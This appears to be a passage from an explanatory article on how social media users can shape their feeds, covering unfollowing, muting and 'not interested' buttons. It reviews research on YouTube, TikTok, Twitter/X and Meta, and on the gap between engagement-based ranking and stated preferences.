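Unfollowing can have a large effect when a few accounts do much of the harm. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, by the psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports a correlational study of 1,447 people and two field experiments on Twitter/X, with 494 and 1,133 participants. In the experiments, the researchers paid people to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers (popular accounts that take an extreme partisan line) and compared them with a control group. Jay Van Bavel, a member of the team, wrote in The Guardian's *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* (2025) that participants received a few dollars and that the researchers measured the effect after a month.

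People paid to unfollow accounts felt 23.5% better about the opposing party than the control group did. How many points that represents depends on the control group's score. If the control group gave the other party an average of 20 out of 100, for example, the unfollowing group's average would be 24.7, which is noticeably higher but still unfavorable.

Participants who unfollowed the influencers also engaged with more accurate news and were more satisfied with their feeds. They were no less active on the platform, which weakens the argument that showing people less divisive material must reduce engagement. Rathje and colleagues compare unfollowing to a scalpel because it removes a few harmful parts of a feed and leaves the rest.

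The effect on hostility lasted at least six months. Van Bavel has also described lower hostility after 11 months, but in the Guardian article this applies to participants who kept to their "healthier newsfeed". They chose not to refollow the accounts and may have been less hostile for other reasons, so the six-month comparison with the control group is stronger evidence.

Van Bavel's accounts of how many people refollowed the influencers differ. The Guardian article says nearly half declined to, but in a 2024 PBS interview, *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality* (Yang, Young and Vela), Van Bavel said that most declined. On either account, a large share of participants did not want the influencers back. This suggests that many people follow accounts they wouldn't miss, and that a trial period without them could help people find out which ones. Van Bavel also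 said that, in a separate condition, the researchers paid people to follow uplifting and educational accounts. Those participants reported greater well-being and wanted to continue.

The result is consistent with the 40% limit in the invented example. Van Bavel writes that 10% of users produce about 97% of political tweets, so removing a handful of prolific accounts may take out a large part of what a person sees. Hostility also need not fall in proportion to the number of posts, since the most inflammatory posts may cause most of it. And if people have fewer inflammatory posts to reply to, the ranking system may gradually recommend fewer of them, though this mechanism is a guess.

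The finding may not apply to ordinary use. The experiments covered one platform and ended by October 2024, before X moved to its Grok-based ranking. They also relied on participants' own reports of how they felt. Most importantly, participants were paid and had a target, so the experiments show what can happen when people unfollow hyperpartisan influencers, but not that many people would do so unprompted.

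### Unfollowing people one knows

Unless they are paid, people seem slow to unfollow even accounts that spread falsehoods, especially if those accounts follow them back. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (2024) found that Twitter users unfollowed 2.14% of the misinformation spreaders who did not follow them back, but only 0.89% of those who did. After adjustment for other factors, being followed back lowered the probability of unfollowing by 1.34 percentage points, more than any other predictor in the analysis.

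Social pressure is a plausible explanation. People who follow each other are more likely to be friends, relatives or colleagues, and the person unfollowed may notice and take it as a judgement. But people who follow each other may also agree more or like each other's posts, so the gap probably overstates the effect of social pressure. The same analysis found that people were somewhat more likely to unfollow spreaders who posted often and whose posts they had seen more of at the start. Some users may therefore unfollow an account because they see too many of its posts, whatever they think of the content.

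Politics also affects whom people cut off. *Partisan Blocking* (Kaiser, Vaccari and Chadwick, 2022) examined whether people would block or unfollow a friend who shared misinformation, and how much this depended on the friend's politics. It concluded that biased responses contribute to polarised networks. Vaccari told Nieman Lab (2022) that tools for avoiding people who share misinformation would not be a problem if used neutrally, but that people apply them "in a way that is partisan". Participants in the paid experiments were told to drop hyperpartisan accounts, but people acting on their own may do nearly the reverse, keeping misleading friends they agree with and dropping those they don't.

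Mutes and snoozes avoid much of the social awkwardness because the other person can't see them. A user can stop seeing a colleague's posts without explaining it at work. A snooze also suits a temporary irritation, such as a friend's month of wedding planning, because the posts come back automatically.

Because muting is private, friends may assume that the user has seen their news. Someone who muted a friend over politics could miss a post about a bereavement. A mute also covers only the muted person's account, so after a break-up, an ex-partner can still appear in a mutual friend's photographs.

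## "Not interested" and "show fewer posts" buttons

A negative-feedback button lets a user point to an example of what they don't want to see, without having to name a word or an account to mute. This helps someone who is tired of boastful posts about work but can't think of a word that would filter them out. The drawback is that the ranking system has to infer what kind of post the user wants less of.

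### What happens after a press

When a user presses one of these buttons, the app usually hides the post at once. Hiding it requires no prediction, and on X it changes little because a filter normally keeps posts the user has already seen out of later feeds. The platform may also add the press to the user's history, which the ranking model uses the next time it scores posts, or to the data used to train the model to predict what people who reject one kind of post tend to reject next. The user can't tell from the post's disappearance whether the press will affect similar posts, because the app would hide the post just as quickly if the platform then ignored the press.

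It is difficult to guess why someone pressed "not interested" because people press it for many reasons. Someone who rejects a video of a man shouting about a football transfer may have seen the clip already, dislike that presenter, be bored with football or hate shouting.

*CoNRec* (2026), which describes a system for predicting what users will reject, gives the example of a user who dislikes bulky footwear and wired audio equipment. Simple rules hide too many products, while conventional models miss bulky slippers because none have come up before. In the paper's measurements, a user's next rejection matched their main dislike only 7% of the time, and one of their top four dislikes 17% of the time. Counting a week of rejections raised coverage of the top four to 48%. A system that reacted strongly to every press would therefore often respond to something incidental.

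People also rarely press these buttons. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined data from 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The median user watched 4,623 videos during the study period, but only about 29% of users made a report or pressed a "do not recommend" button even once.

A platform can compensate by giving rejections more weight, as X does in its scoring formula, but the model still has few examples to learn from. Adding other kinds of data doesn't necessarily help. *CoNRec* reports that predictions of what users would reject got much worse after adding a list of positive interactions three times as long as the list of rejections.

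### Mozilla's experiment on YouTube

Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons with real users between December 2021 and June 2022. YouTube has had more than four years to change its system since then, so the results show how the buttons worked at the time and may not apply to the current ones.

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reported on 22,722 volunteers who installed Mozilla's RegretsReporter browser extension. For most volunteers, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. The button looked the same to everyone who had it, but the extension randomly assigned what it did. Depending on the group, pressing it sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested" or a "don't recommend channel", or removed the video from the user's watch history. In the control group, pressing it sent nothing. Another group had no button, so that Mozilla could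 study how often people gave feedback without it.

Random assignment matters because people who choose different buttons may want different things. Someone who blocks a channel may be angrier than someone who presses "dislike", and may also change what they watch afterwards. Mozilla's design separates the effect of each button from these differences.

To measure the effect, Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* gives the example of someone who rejects a vaccine-sceptical video and is then recommended a cat video, a music video and another vaccine-sceptical video. Of these three pairs, the last is a "bad recommendation" because its two videos are too similar. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 24 research assistants rated 44,434 pairs. The team then used a machine learning model to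 estimate similarity for the rest of the 163 million pairs it could analyse.

In the control group, 39% of the pairs in the main comparison were bad. The rate was 35% with "dislike" or "not interested", 28% with removal from the watch history and 22% with "don't recommend channel". These rates come from Tubefilter (2022), which mistakenly described the first as a share of participants rather than of video pairs. The share of bad recommendations that a signal prevented is:

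Share prevented = 1 − (rate with the signal ÷ rate in the control group)

For "don't recommend channel", this gives 1 − (22 ÷ 39), or about 44%. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a summary page for the study, gives 43%, presumably because Mozilla used unrounded rates. It gives 29% for removing a video from the watch history, 12% for "dislike" and 11% for "not interested".

The 39% rate comes from pairs with a high risk of being bad, and Mozilla warned that the absolute rates do not represent all recommendations. Across all pairs, the control group's rate was about 2.3%. If each signal had the same proportional effect across all pairs, someone who rejected a video would get about 23 similar ones in the next 1,000 recommendations with no signal, 20 after "not interested" and 13 after "don't recommend channel".

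Blocking a channel prevented most recommendations from that channel. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the group whose button presses blocked the channel. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because participants later watched the channel, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain all of them.

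The signals' effects did not change significantly over time. Bad recommendations became less common over the weeks in every group, including the control group, perhaps because popular subjects changed or because YouTube gradually gave less weight to old interests. A user might mistake this decline for a delayed effect of the button.

Mozilla also found that its one-click button more than doubled how often people gave feedback. Among participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times, those with the button did so 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 for those using only YouTube's own controls. Negative feedback may therefore be rare partly because platforms make it inconvenient to give.

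### What users noticed

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people who had downloaded the extension. Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* reports that, of those who described using YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% had seen a change, and 23.0% described a mixed result. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom probably joined because they were unhappy with YouTube, so these percentages don't apply to YouTube users in general.

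In the mixed group, 23.7% said that unwanted videos went away at first but gradually returned. "Eventually it always comes back," one person wrote. Another 12.3% said that blocking a channel worked but that YouTube then recommended similar videos from other channels, and 9.3% reported gradual improvement that took a lot of time and effort.

A button can have a large effect on a feed and still disappoint someone who expected the subject to disappear. One respondent had been trying to get rid of music theory videos, which fell from half of the homepage to about a sixth. That two-thirds reduction is far larger than Mozilla's experiment found for any button, but the respondent still had to keep rejecting the videos and felt that YouTube had only lowered the priority of the interest.

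### A larger effect on the homepage

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for "not interested". They ran 140 sock-puppet accounts in August 2022, less than two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data, and 139 finished. Each account watched up to 30 minutes of each of 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), the American political left and the American political right. It then repeated one assigned action 40 times.

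Accounts assigned to "not interested" loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first recommendation from a channel on their subject and refreshed the page. If they found no such recommendation, they only refreshed. On average, this cut the subject's share of the top ten homepage recommendations by 88%. Antitheism fell from 42% to 2%, the alt-right from 18% to zero and the political right from 26% to 2%. The political left fell proportionally less, from 28% to 10%.

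Each of these figures comes from about 50 recommendations (five accounts with ten each), so 2% is a single video. Differences between the subjects may therefore be chance. The evidence for an overall effect is stronger, because the reduction was statistically significant for all four subjects, while accounts that only refreshed the page had no significant change.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. About 44% had not known the "not interested" button existed. Those who had used a control to remove unwanted recommendations rated its effectiveness from 1 to 5. The table shows their ratings alongside the results of the two experiments.

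| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average cut in the subject's homepage share (Liu and colleagues) | Users' rating out of 5 (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones | 2.52 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |

"Not interested" ranked last in Mozilla's experiment and first in the audit. Users' ratings are closer to Mozilla's order, at least in that both rank channel blocking first. This may be because people can easily see whether a particular channel has disappeared, but would have to count videos to notice that a subject has become less common.

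### How both results could be right

The most important difference is probably the number of presses. The 6,147 Mozilla participants who rejected at least one video rejected an average of about five, on any mixture of subjects. The sock-puppet accounts pressed up to 40 times on one subject within a few hours. *CoNRec* found that a single rejection is hard to interpret and a series of them is much clearer, so the same button could do little for Mozilla's participants and a lot for the sock-puppet accounts.

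The accounts had also watched only 40 videos, so there was little history to outweigh, and by the end they might have rejected as many videos as they had watched. Many of Mozilla's participants probably had years of viewing on record. A button press was also one signal among many. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, wrote in 2021 that the system took account of clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes, according to Gizmodo. The short history may also explain the 77% figure for removing videos from the watch history. The accounts assigned to this action deleted roughly everything they had watched, while Mozilla's participants deleted one video per press.

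The sock-puppet accounts never went back to their subject, whereas Mozilla's participants could reject a video and then watch another one like it. Participants could also use YouTube's own buttons alongside Mozilla's. Liu and colleagues count both as possible confounds. Random assignment should have spread such behaviour evenly across Mozilla's groups, so the comparison between the buttons is still fair. But if people in the control group also pressed "not interested" in YouTube's menu, the measured effect would be smaller than the real one.

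Mozilla found the controls slightly less effective on recommendations beside a playing video than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found that none of the actions had a significant effect there. Liu's test accounts always loaded a video on the unwanted subject, so the recommendations were probably based on that video. Someone who keeps opening videos about a subject can expect to see more of them alongside, no matter how often they press the button.

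Mozilla's figures better estimate what pressing a button occasionally did for an ordinary user in 2022, while the figures from Liu and colleagues show what a persistent user could achieve on the homepage. Many people fall between the two and would press perhaps ten times to get rid of a subject. Neither study shows whether that would have been enough.

### A post, a channel or a subject

YouTube objected to how Mozilla measured success. In Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez said that viewers could block a video or a channel, but that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints". Hernandez said that such filtering could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work. On this view, Mozilla faulted the buttons for not doing something YouTube never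 meant them to do.

Mozilla conceded that one press of a button doesn't have to suppress a whole subject, and that what someone does afterwards may justify bringing the subject back. But it argued that these controls were the only ones YouTube offered for preventing unwanted recommendations, so people could reasonably expect them to work. YouTube's objection also doesn't explain why some blocked channels kept appearing.

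The audit suggests that the buttons differed in scope, though not quite as YouTube described. After repeated use of "don't recommend channel", the rejected channels had almost disappeared, but other channels on the same subject still made up 16% to 24% of the homepage. After repeated use of "not interested", no recommendations came from the rejected channels, and other channels on the subject made up at most 10% of the homepage. "Not interested" therefore reduced recommendations on the whole subject, including those from channels the account had never rejected. YouTube may still be right that it applied no topic filter, because a soft signal can almost eliminate a subject from the feed without a rule that excludes it.

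The echo-chamber argument has some force for politics, and Liu and colleagues share the concern that people could use the buttons to avoid opposing views. The argument is much weaker for the horror clips and war footage that some of Mozilla's participants rejected. Mozilla also describes a person who removed a video about what eating cookie dough every week did to a grandmother's bones, a topic that doesn't seem to involve opposing viewpoints. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of medical stories with nearly identical titles, eventually including one about the same grandmother.

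If YouTube's system still works as it did in 2022, a user who wants to remove a subject from the homepage would therefore do better to press "not interested" on every video about it than to block channels one at a time. The channel button is the obvious choice for removing a single channel. The labels don't make this clear, because "not interested" could refer to anything about a video, and users can't tell from it that the button works better with repetition.

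### Pressing and skipping on TikTok

More recent evidence comes from TikTok, where people mostly watch what the For You feed offers and skipping a video is itself a signal. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether pressing "not interested" does more than swiping past.

The team, from Northeastern University in Boston, ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones and found a way to clone accounts. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, altered the data to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. TikTok then personalised the new account's feed as though it had watched the same videos. In a check on four clones, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the amount of cooking content in the clones' feeds from that in the original account's feed. Cloning let the team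 give several accounts the same viewing history, have each behave differently, and attribute later differences between their feeds to that behaviour, apart from chance variation.

The researchers chose cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. Cooking is mostly harmless, while fitness videos can worsen some people's body image and betting videos may encourage gambling. To create an interest, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the others. Cooking and betting videos each made up 44.5% of those 200, and fitness videos made up 38%. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, cooking videos made up 8.5%, and fitness and betting videos 1.5% each.

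A preliminary test used six clones of a cooking account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped every video, and two pressed "not interested" on cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that pressed "not interested". The feeds of this last group were no longer significantly different from those of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

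The software that identified cooking videos missed about a fifth of the ones that people judged to be about cooking. The real shares of cooking videos were therefore probably somewhat higher than measured, but this should have affected all the accounts about equally.

The accounts that pressed the button watched each cooking video first, so TikTok received a sign of interest and then a refusal. The refusal had the greater effect, which counts against the idea that watch time always overrides what users say. Pressing the button without watching the video may have an even stronger effect, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

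The main experiment compared skipping videos with pressing the button in fifteen runs, five for each topic. Both usually reduced the number of videos on the topic over time. Pressing the button left significantly fewer than skipping did in ten runs, and the difference was not significant in the other five. On this evidence, pressing the button is the better choice, but skipping alone will sometimes work about as well.

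### What happened when accounts resumed watching

Each run then continued for another 200 videos. Two accounts had been skipping videos on the topic, and two had been pressing the button. In each pair, one account carried on as before and the other went back to watching every video on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the account that resumed watching saw significantly more videos on the topic than the account that had not.

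| Topic | Pressing reduced the topic more than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Across the three topics, the rejected topic returned on 11 of 15 accounts after skipping and on 5 of 15 after pressing the button. Pressing the button therefore seems to have made a topic somewhat less likely to return. The differences between topics are much less certain, because each topic had only five runs. Betting returned least often, and its rarity on TikTok doesn't easily explain this, because fitness was just as rare in the feeds of accounts with no interest in either.

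The test also requires a fairly large difference between the two accounts to count a run as a relapse. For example, if one account saw 4 videos on the topic out of 200 and the other saw 13, the difference would fall short of the 99% confidence level the researchers required. Some topics may therefore have partly returned in runs that do not count as relapses.

In the experiment, every account that stopped pressing "Not interested" also started watching the topic again. None stopped pressing and then scrolled past the topic, which is probably what most people would do once their feed had improved. Whether the topic returns for them is still unknown. Some press coverage gave the impression that videos come back as soon as a user stops pressing the button. PCWPlus' *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel" gombja*, a Hungarian article, said unwanted videos could reappear within minutes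 of a user stopping. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* opened with a similar statement, although it later described the test correctly. The paper's abstract is also loosely worded, referring to accounts that "cease to indicate disinterest".

Kaplan and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to real users. Their accounts only watched, skipped and pressed "not interested", while people also like, share, comment, report videos and follow creators. Each account had one interest and rejected it without exception. None took up a new interest, which might have helped displace the old one. The results describe TikTok at one point in time, and the company could change how it responds to the button. The researchers add that a statistically significant reduction may still fall short of what users expect, so their findings don't contradict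 people who say the button didn't work for them.

### Whether renewed watching should cancel a refusal

A relapse may not be a fault. The accounts in the experiment watched every cooking video they came across, which from a real person would be good evidence of renewed interest. Someone who rejected cooking videos after a month of too many, then took up baking, would want the feed to adapt. *CoNRec* points out that many systems instead permanently remove items a user has disliked, so the user never gets a chance to show that their taste has changed.

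But people also watch things they have good reason to avoid. Kaplan and colleagues use the word "relapse" for a return to something a person had been trying to curb. Someone trying to stop gambling may reject betting videos on a calm afternoon and watch one late at night. If the platform treats the late-night viewing as a change of mind, it disregards the refusal in exactly the situation the person was preparing for.

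Letting a view undo an earlier request to see less of something also affects people who never go back to what they rejected. Some of Mozilla's survey respondents avoided videos they wanted to watch, including guilty pleasures, because they feared getting more of the same. Others blamed themselves for spoiling their recommendations by accidentally opening a clickbait video.

The right policy depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If TikTok resumes showing cooking videos to someone who still doesn't want them, the person loses a few seconds swiping past them. The same mistake with betting videos could lead the person to lose money. A press of "not interested" doesn't show which case applies, so a platform that treats all presses alike will hide some subjects for too long or bring others back too soon.

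By default, a platform could reasonably require more evidence to reverse a refusal than to form a new interest. TikTok's lower relapse rate after pressing the button is consistent with such a policy, but the accounts watched everything on the topic, so the result doesn't show how much watching it takes to reverse a refusal. Alternatively, after someone watches several videos on a subject they had rejected, the app could ask whether they still want to see less of it. But the question would be an unwelcome reminder for someone avoiding a painful subject.

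## Why ranking favours what people do over what they say they want

Social media feeds rank posts mostly by what economists call "revealed preferences", which are inferred from people's choices, rather than by stated preferences, which are what people say they want. A platform can record every press of "not interested" and still give more weight to a few minutes of watching. Three plausible reasons are that people rarely state their preferences, that their past behaviour is a good guide to what they will do next, and that companies that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer.

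Usage data and experiments support the first two reasons. The third is partly inferred from how the companies make money, because outsiders can rarely see why a company chose a particular weight.

### How rarely people say what they want

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a one-day workshop with people from seven major platforms, as well as public and leaked documents. Most of the platforms said that only a few percent of their users used any ranking control other than following. On Facebook, people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

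Short-video apps have the same problem, as *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* found at Kuaishou. *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (2023) concluded that deliberate rejections were too rare to improve predictions much, and that skips were far easier to collect.

The few people who use controls may also be unrepresentative. Cunningham and colleagues report that some people block or report posts strategically, to influence what others see. If a platform gave every button press great weight in everyone's ranking, a small and possibly hostile group could shape other people's feeds, so some platforms cap these signals.

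People use these controls so little partly because of how they are designed, as Mozilla's one-click button suggested. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform at the workshop increased use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find.

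Sparse feedback can still be useful. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of each post to help predict which posts people would dislike. Adding these predictions to its ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. Sparse feedback is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to learning one person's tastes than to finding posts that many people dislike.

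### What behaviour predicts

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how much survey answers add to the data a platform already has. They built a model to predict whether people would return to watch recommended videos the next day, using their past activity, details of the videos and some demographic information. Given one person who returned and one who didn't, the model rated the first as more likely to return 83% of the time. Adding people's answers about whether a video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference.

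Predicting what people will say is harder than predicting what they will do. One platform told the workshop that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

Experiments also show that ranked feeds keep people on a platform for longer. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. However, these experiments compared a chronological feed with each company's whole ranking system, which includes much more than predicted engagement. They don't show how people would respond to a feed that ranked posts by stated preferences.

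### Advertising and short experiments

Platforms' business models rely on capturing attention for advertising revenue, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. This gives a company a reason to give less weight to a "not interested" click when acting on it would remove something the user tends to watch. This incentive is not direct evidence that any company does so.

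The way companies test changes could unintentionally produce the same bias. Cunningham and colleagues say that experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active than others after a month, with about 0.4% more post views, but less active after two years.

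These quality scores rate a post the same way for every viewer, so they are not stated preferences. But the same difficulty would apply to a control that reduced viewing at first and brought people back over several years, because a two-week test would measure the lost viewing and miss most of the benefit.

### How a well-meaning platform can make users worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that has no profit motive and wants to make its users happy, but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

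In the model, a user sees items one at a time, and two "selves" determine whether they continue. The impulsive self, system 1, reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self, system 2, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how often system 1 is likely to take over. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants.

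Four numbers determine the outcome:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing during each item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

Until system 2 has had enough, each item brings the user a net gain of v − W. After that, further items are worth nothing and cost W each, until one fails to appeal to system 1 and the user can leave. On average, this gives:

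Items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Net value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

For example, suppose W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.8. System 2 then wants five items on average, for a net value of 10. If p is 0.8, the user also sees four unwanted items, which reduces the net value to 6. The table shows what happens as p rises, first with v fixed at 3 and then with v rising too.

| p | Items viewed | Net value if v = 3 | Net value if v = 3 + p |
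|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 | 0 |

With v fixed, every increase in viewing makes the user worse off. The platform sees sessions get longer until moreishness (p) passes 10/11, or about 0.91, when the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p changes, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

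If better items also make the user want to see more, the user benefits at first, and net value peaks at a p of about 0.55. But the table shows the same numbers of items viewed in both cases, so the platform couldn't tell from session lengths whether it was helping the user.

The model doesn't show how often either case occurs on real platforms. It also assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them, which is questionable for people who open an app out of habit. Its main contribution is to show that a feed can leave people worse off even if the company isn't trying to exploit them, so users' regret alone is weak evidence about the company's motives.

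Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. But they warn against simply minimising regretted time, because someone who never opens the app has no regretted time.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between Twitter's ranking and users' stated preferences. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, saying whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, how it made them feel, and, if it was political, whether it expressed hostility to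 the other side.

Participants rated tweets in the ranked feed only slightly higher than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings typically vary). They rated political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but the extra time was a poor measure of how much more they valued what they saw.

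The ranked feed's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), and its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both by 0.24 standard deviations). Reading the ranked tweets made people feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their ranking brings users back.

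Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. Each person had rated about 20 tweets. The researchers scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ranked one.

But most of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The simulated feed contained less hostility towards readers' own side, but about as much towards their opponents. Following people's stated preferences would thus have made their feeds calmer but more one-sided. In a further simulation, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side, so the trade-off may be avoidable.

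The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could search far more widely for civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit captured their feeds at single moments, before X replaced its ranking system. The audit shows which tweets people said they wanted, but not whether they would be happier after months with a different feed.

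Later research on X points in a similar direction. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

### When stated preferences mislead

What people say can also be a poor guide to what they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. Their engagement may misrepresent what they want, or they may have given the more respectable answer. To reduce the risk of the latter, the researchers had participants design a feed for an invented person instead of themselves. They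 chose interviewees who showed a gap between what they said and did, so the study can't show how common that gap is.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Participants in the workshop reported big differences between asking whether a post makes someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also said that when a survey offers a scale from 1 to 5, nearly everyone picks one of the top two scores.

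People may not know what they want until something prompts them to think about it, and their preferences change. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that adjusted 15 people's YouTube Shorts feeds to match their stated preferences. Over ten days, people who received prompts while scrolling refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to do so unprompted. With prompts, 49.3% of the feed was content people wanted, compared with 20.3% without. The sample is small, but it suggests that a preference stated once and never revisited may soon be out of date. This gives platforms some reason to let such instructions fade, as Facebook did in 2023 when it made the effect of "Show Less" on reels temporary (Meta, *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels*, 2023).

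People can also use their behaviour to say what they want. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, and found that people clicked or skipped posts on purpose to steer their recommendations. Someone who wants more variety might quickly skip videos they usually enjoy, which a ranking system could easily mistake for dislike.

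Inferences from behaviour are often right, at least about broad interests. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that infers people's interests from their activity and lists them in plain language. When 393 users reviewed the interests shown, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed without personal interest, and 29% were passing interests. But someone can agree that they are interested in celebrity gossip and still want to see less of it.

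In the same system, declared interests can appear to improve or worsen recommendations, depending on the measure. Instagram users liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched interests they had declared, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on the matching videos and were more likely to skip them within three seconds. This was a comparison of different videos, not an experiment, so other differences between the videos may explain the result.

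### Whether asking people brings them back

Companies would have a commercial reason to act on stated preferences if doing so made people return more often. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that several platforms had found a link between predicted survey answers and long-term retention, but said they knew of no clear public evidence for it. Meta has since published results from two sets of experiments.

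Bakhshi and colleagues found that asking people how likely they were to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this" did help predict who would return. With the answers added, the model's success at separating returners from non-returners rose from 83% to 86%, and from 63% to 70% for people with little recorded activity. When the researchers used predicted answers to adjust the ranking in a 14-day experiment, "not interested" presses fell by 2.6%, but sessions per user rose by only 0.03%. Two weeks is too short to show a long-term effect.

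Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports larger gains from asking people how well videos matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a true interest, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In tests on more than 10 million users, adding its predictions to the ranking increased total engagement by 5.2% and reduced low survey ratings by 6.84%. Meta says retention also improved, but gives no figure.

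Ranking by interest helped retention, although Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers about interest didn't help predict who would return. These findings could both be true if one person's answer about one video is a poor predictor of whether they will return the next day, but choosing better videos for everyone gradually makes people more likely to return.

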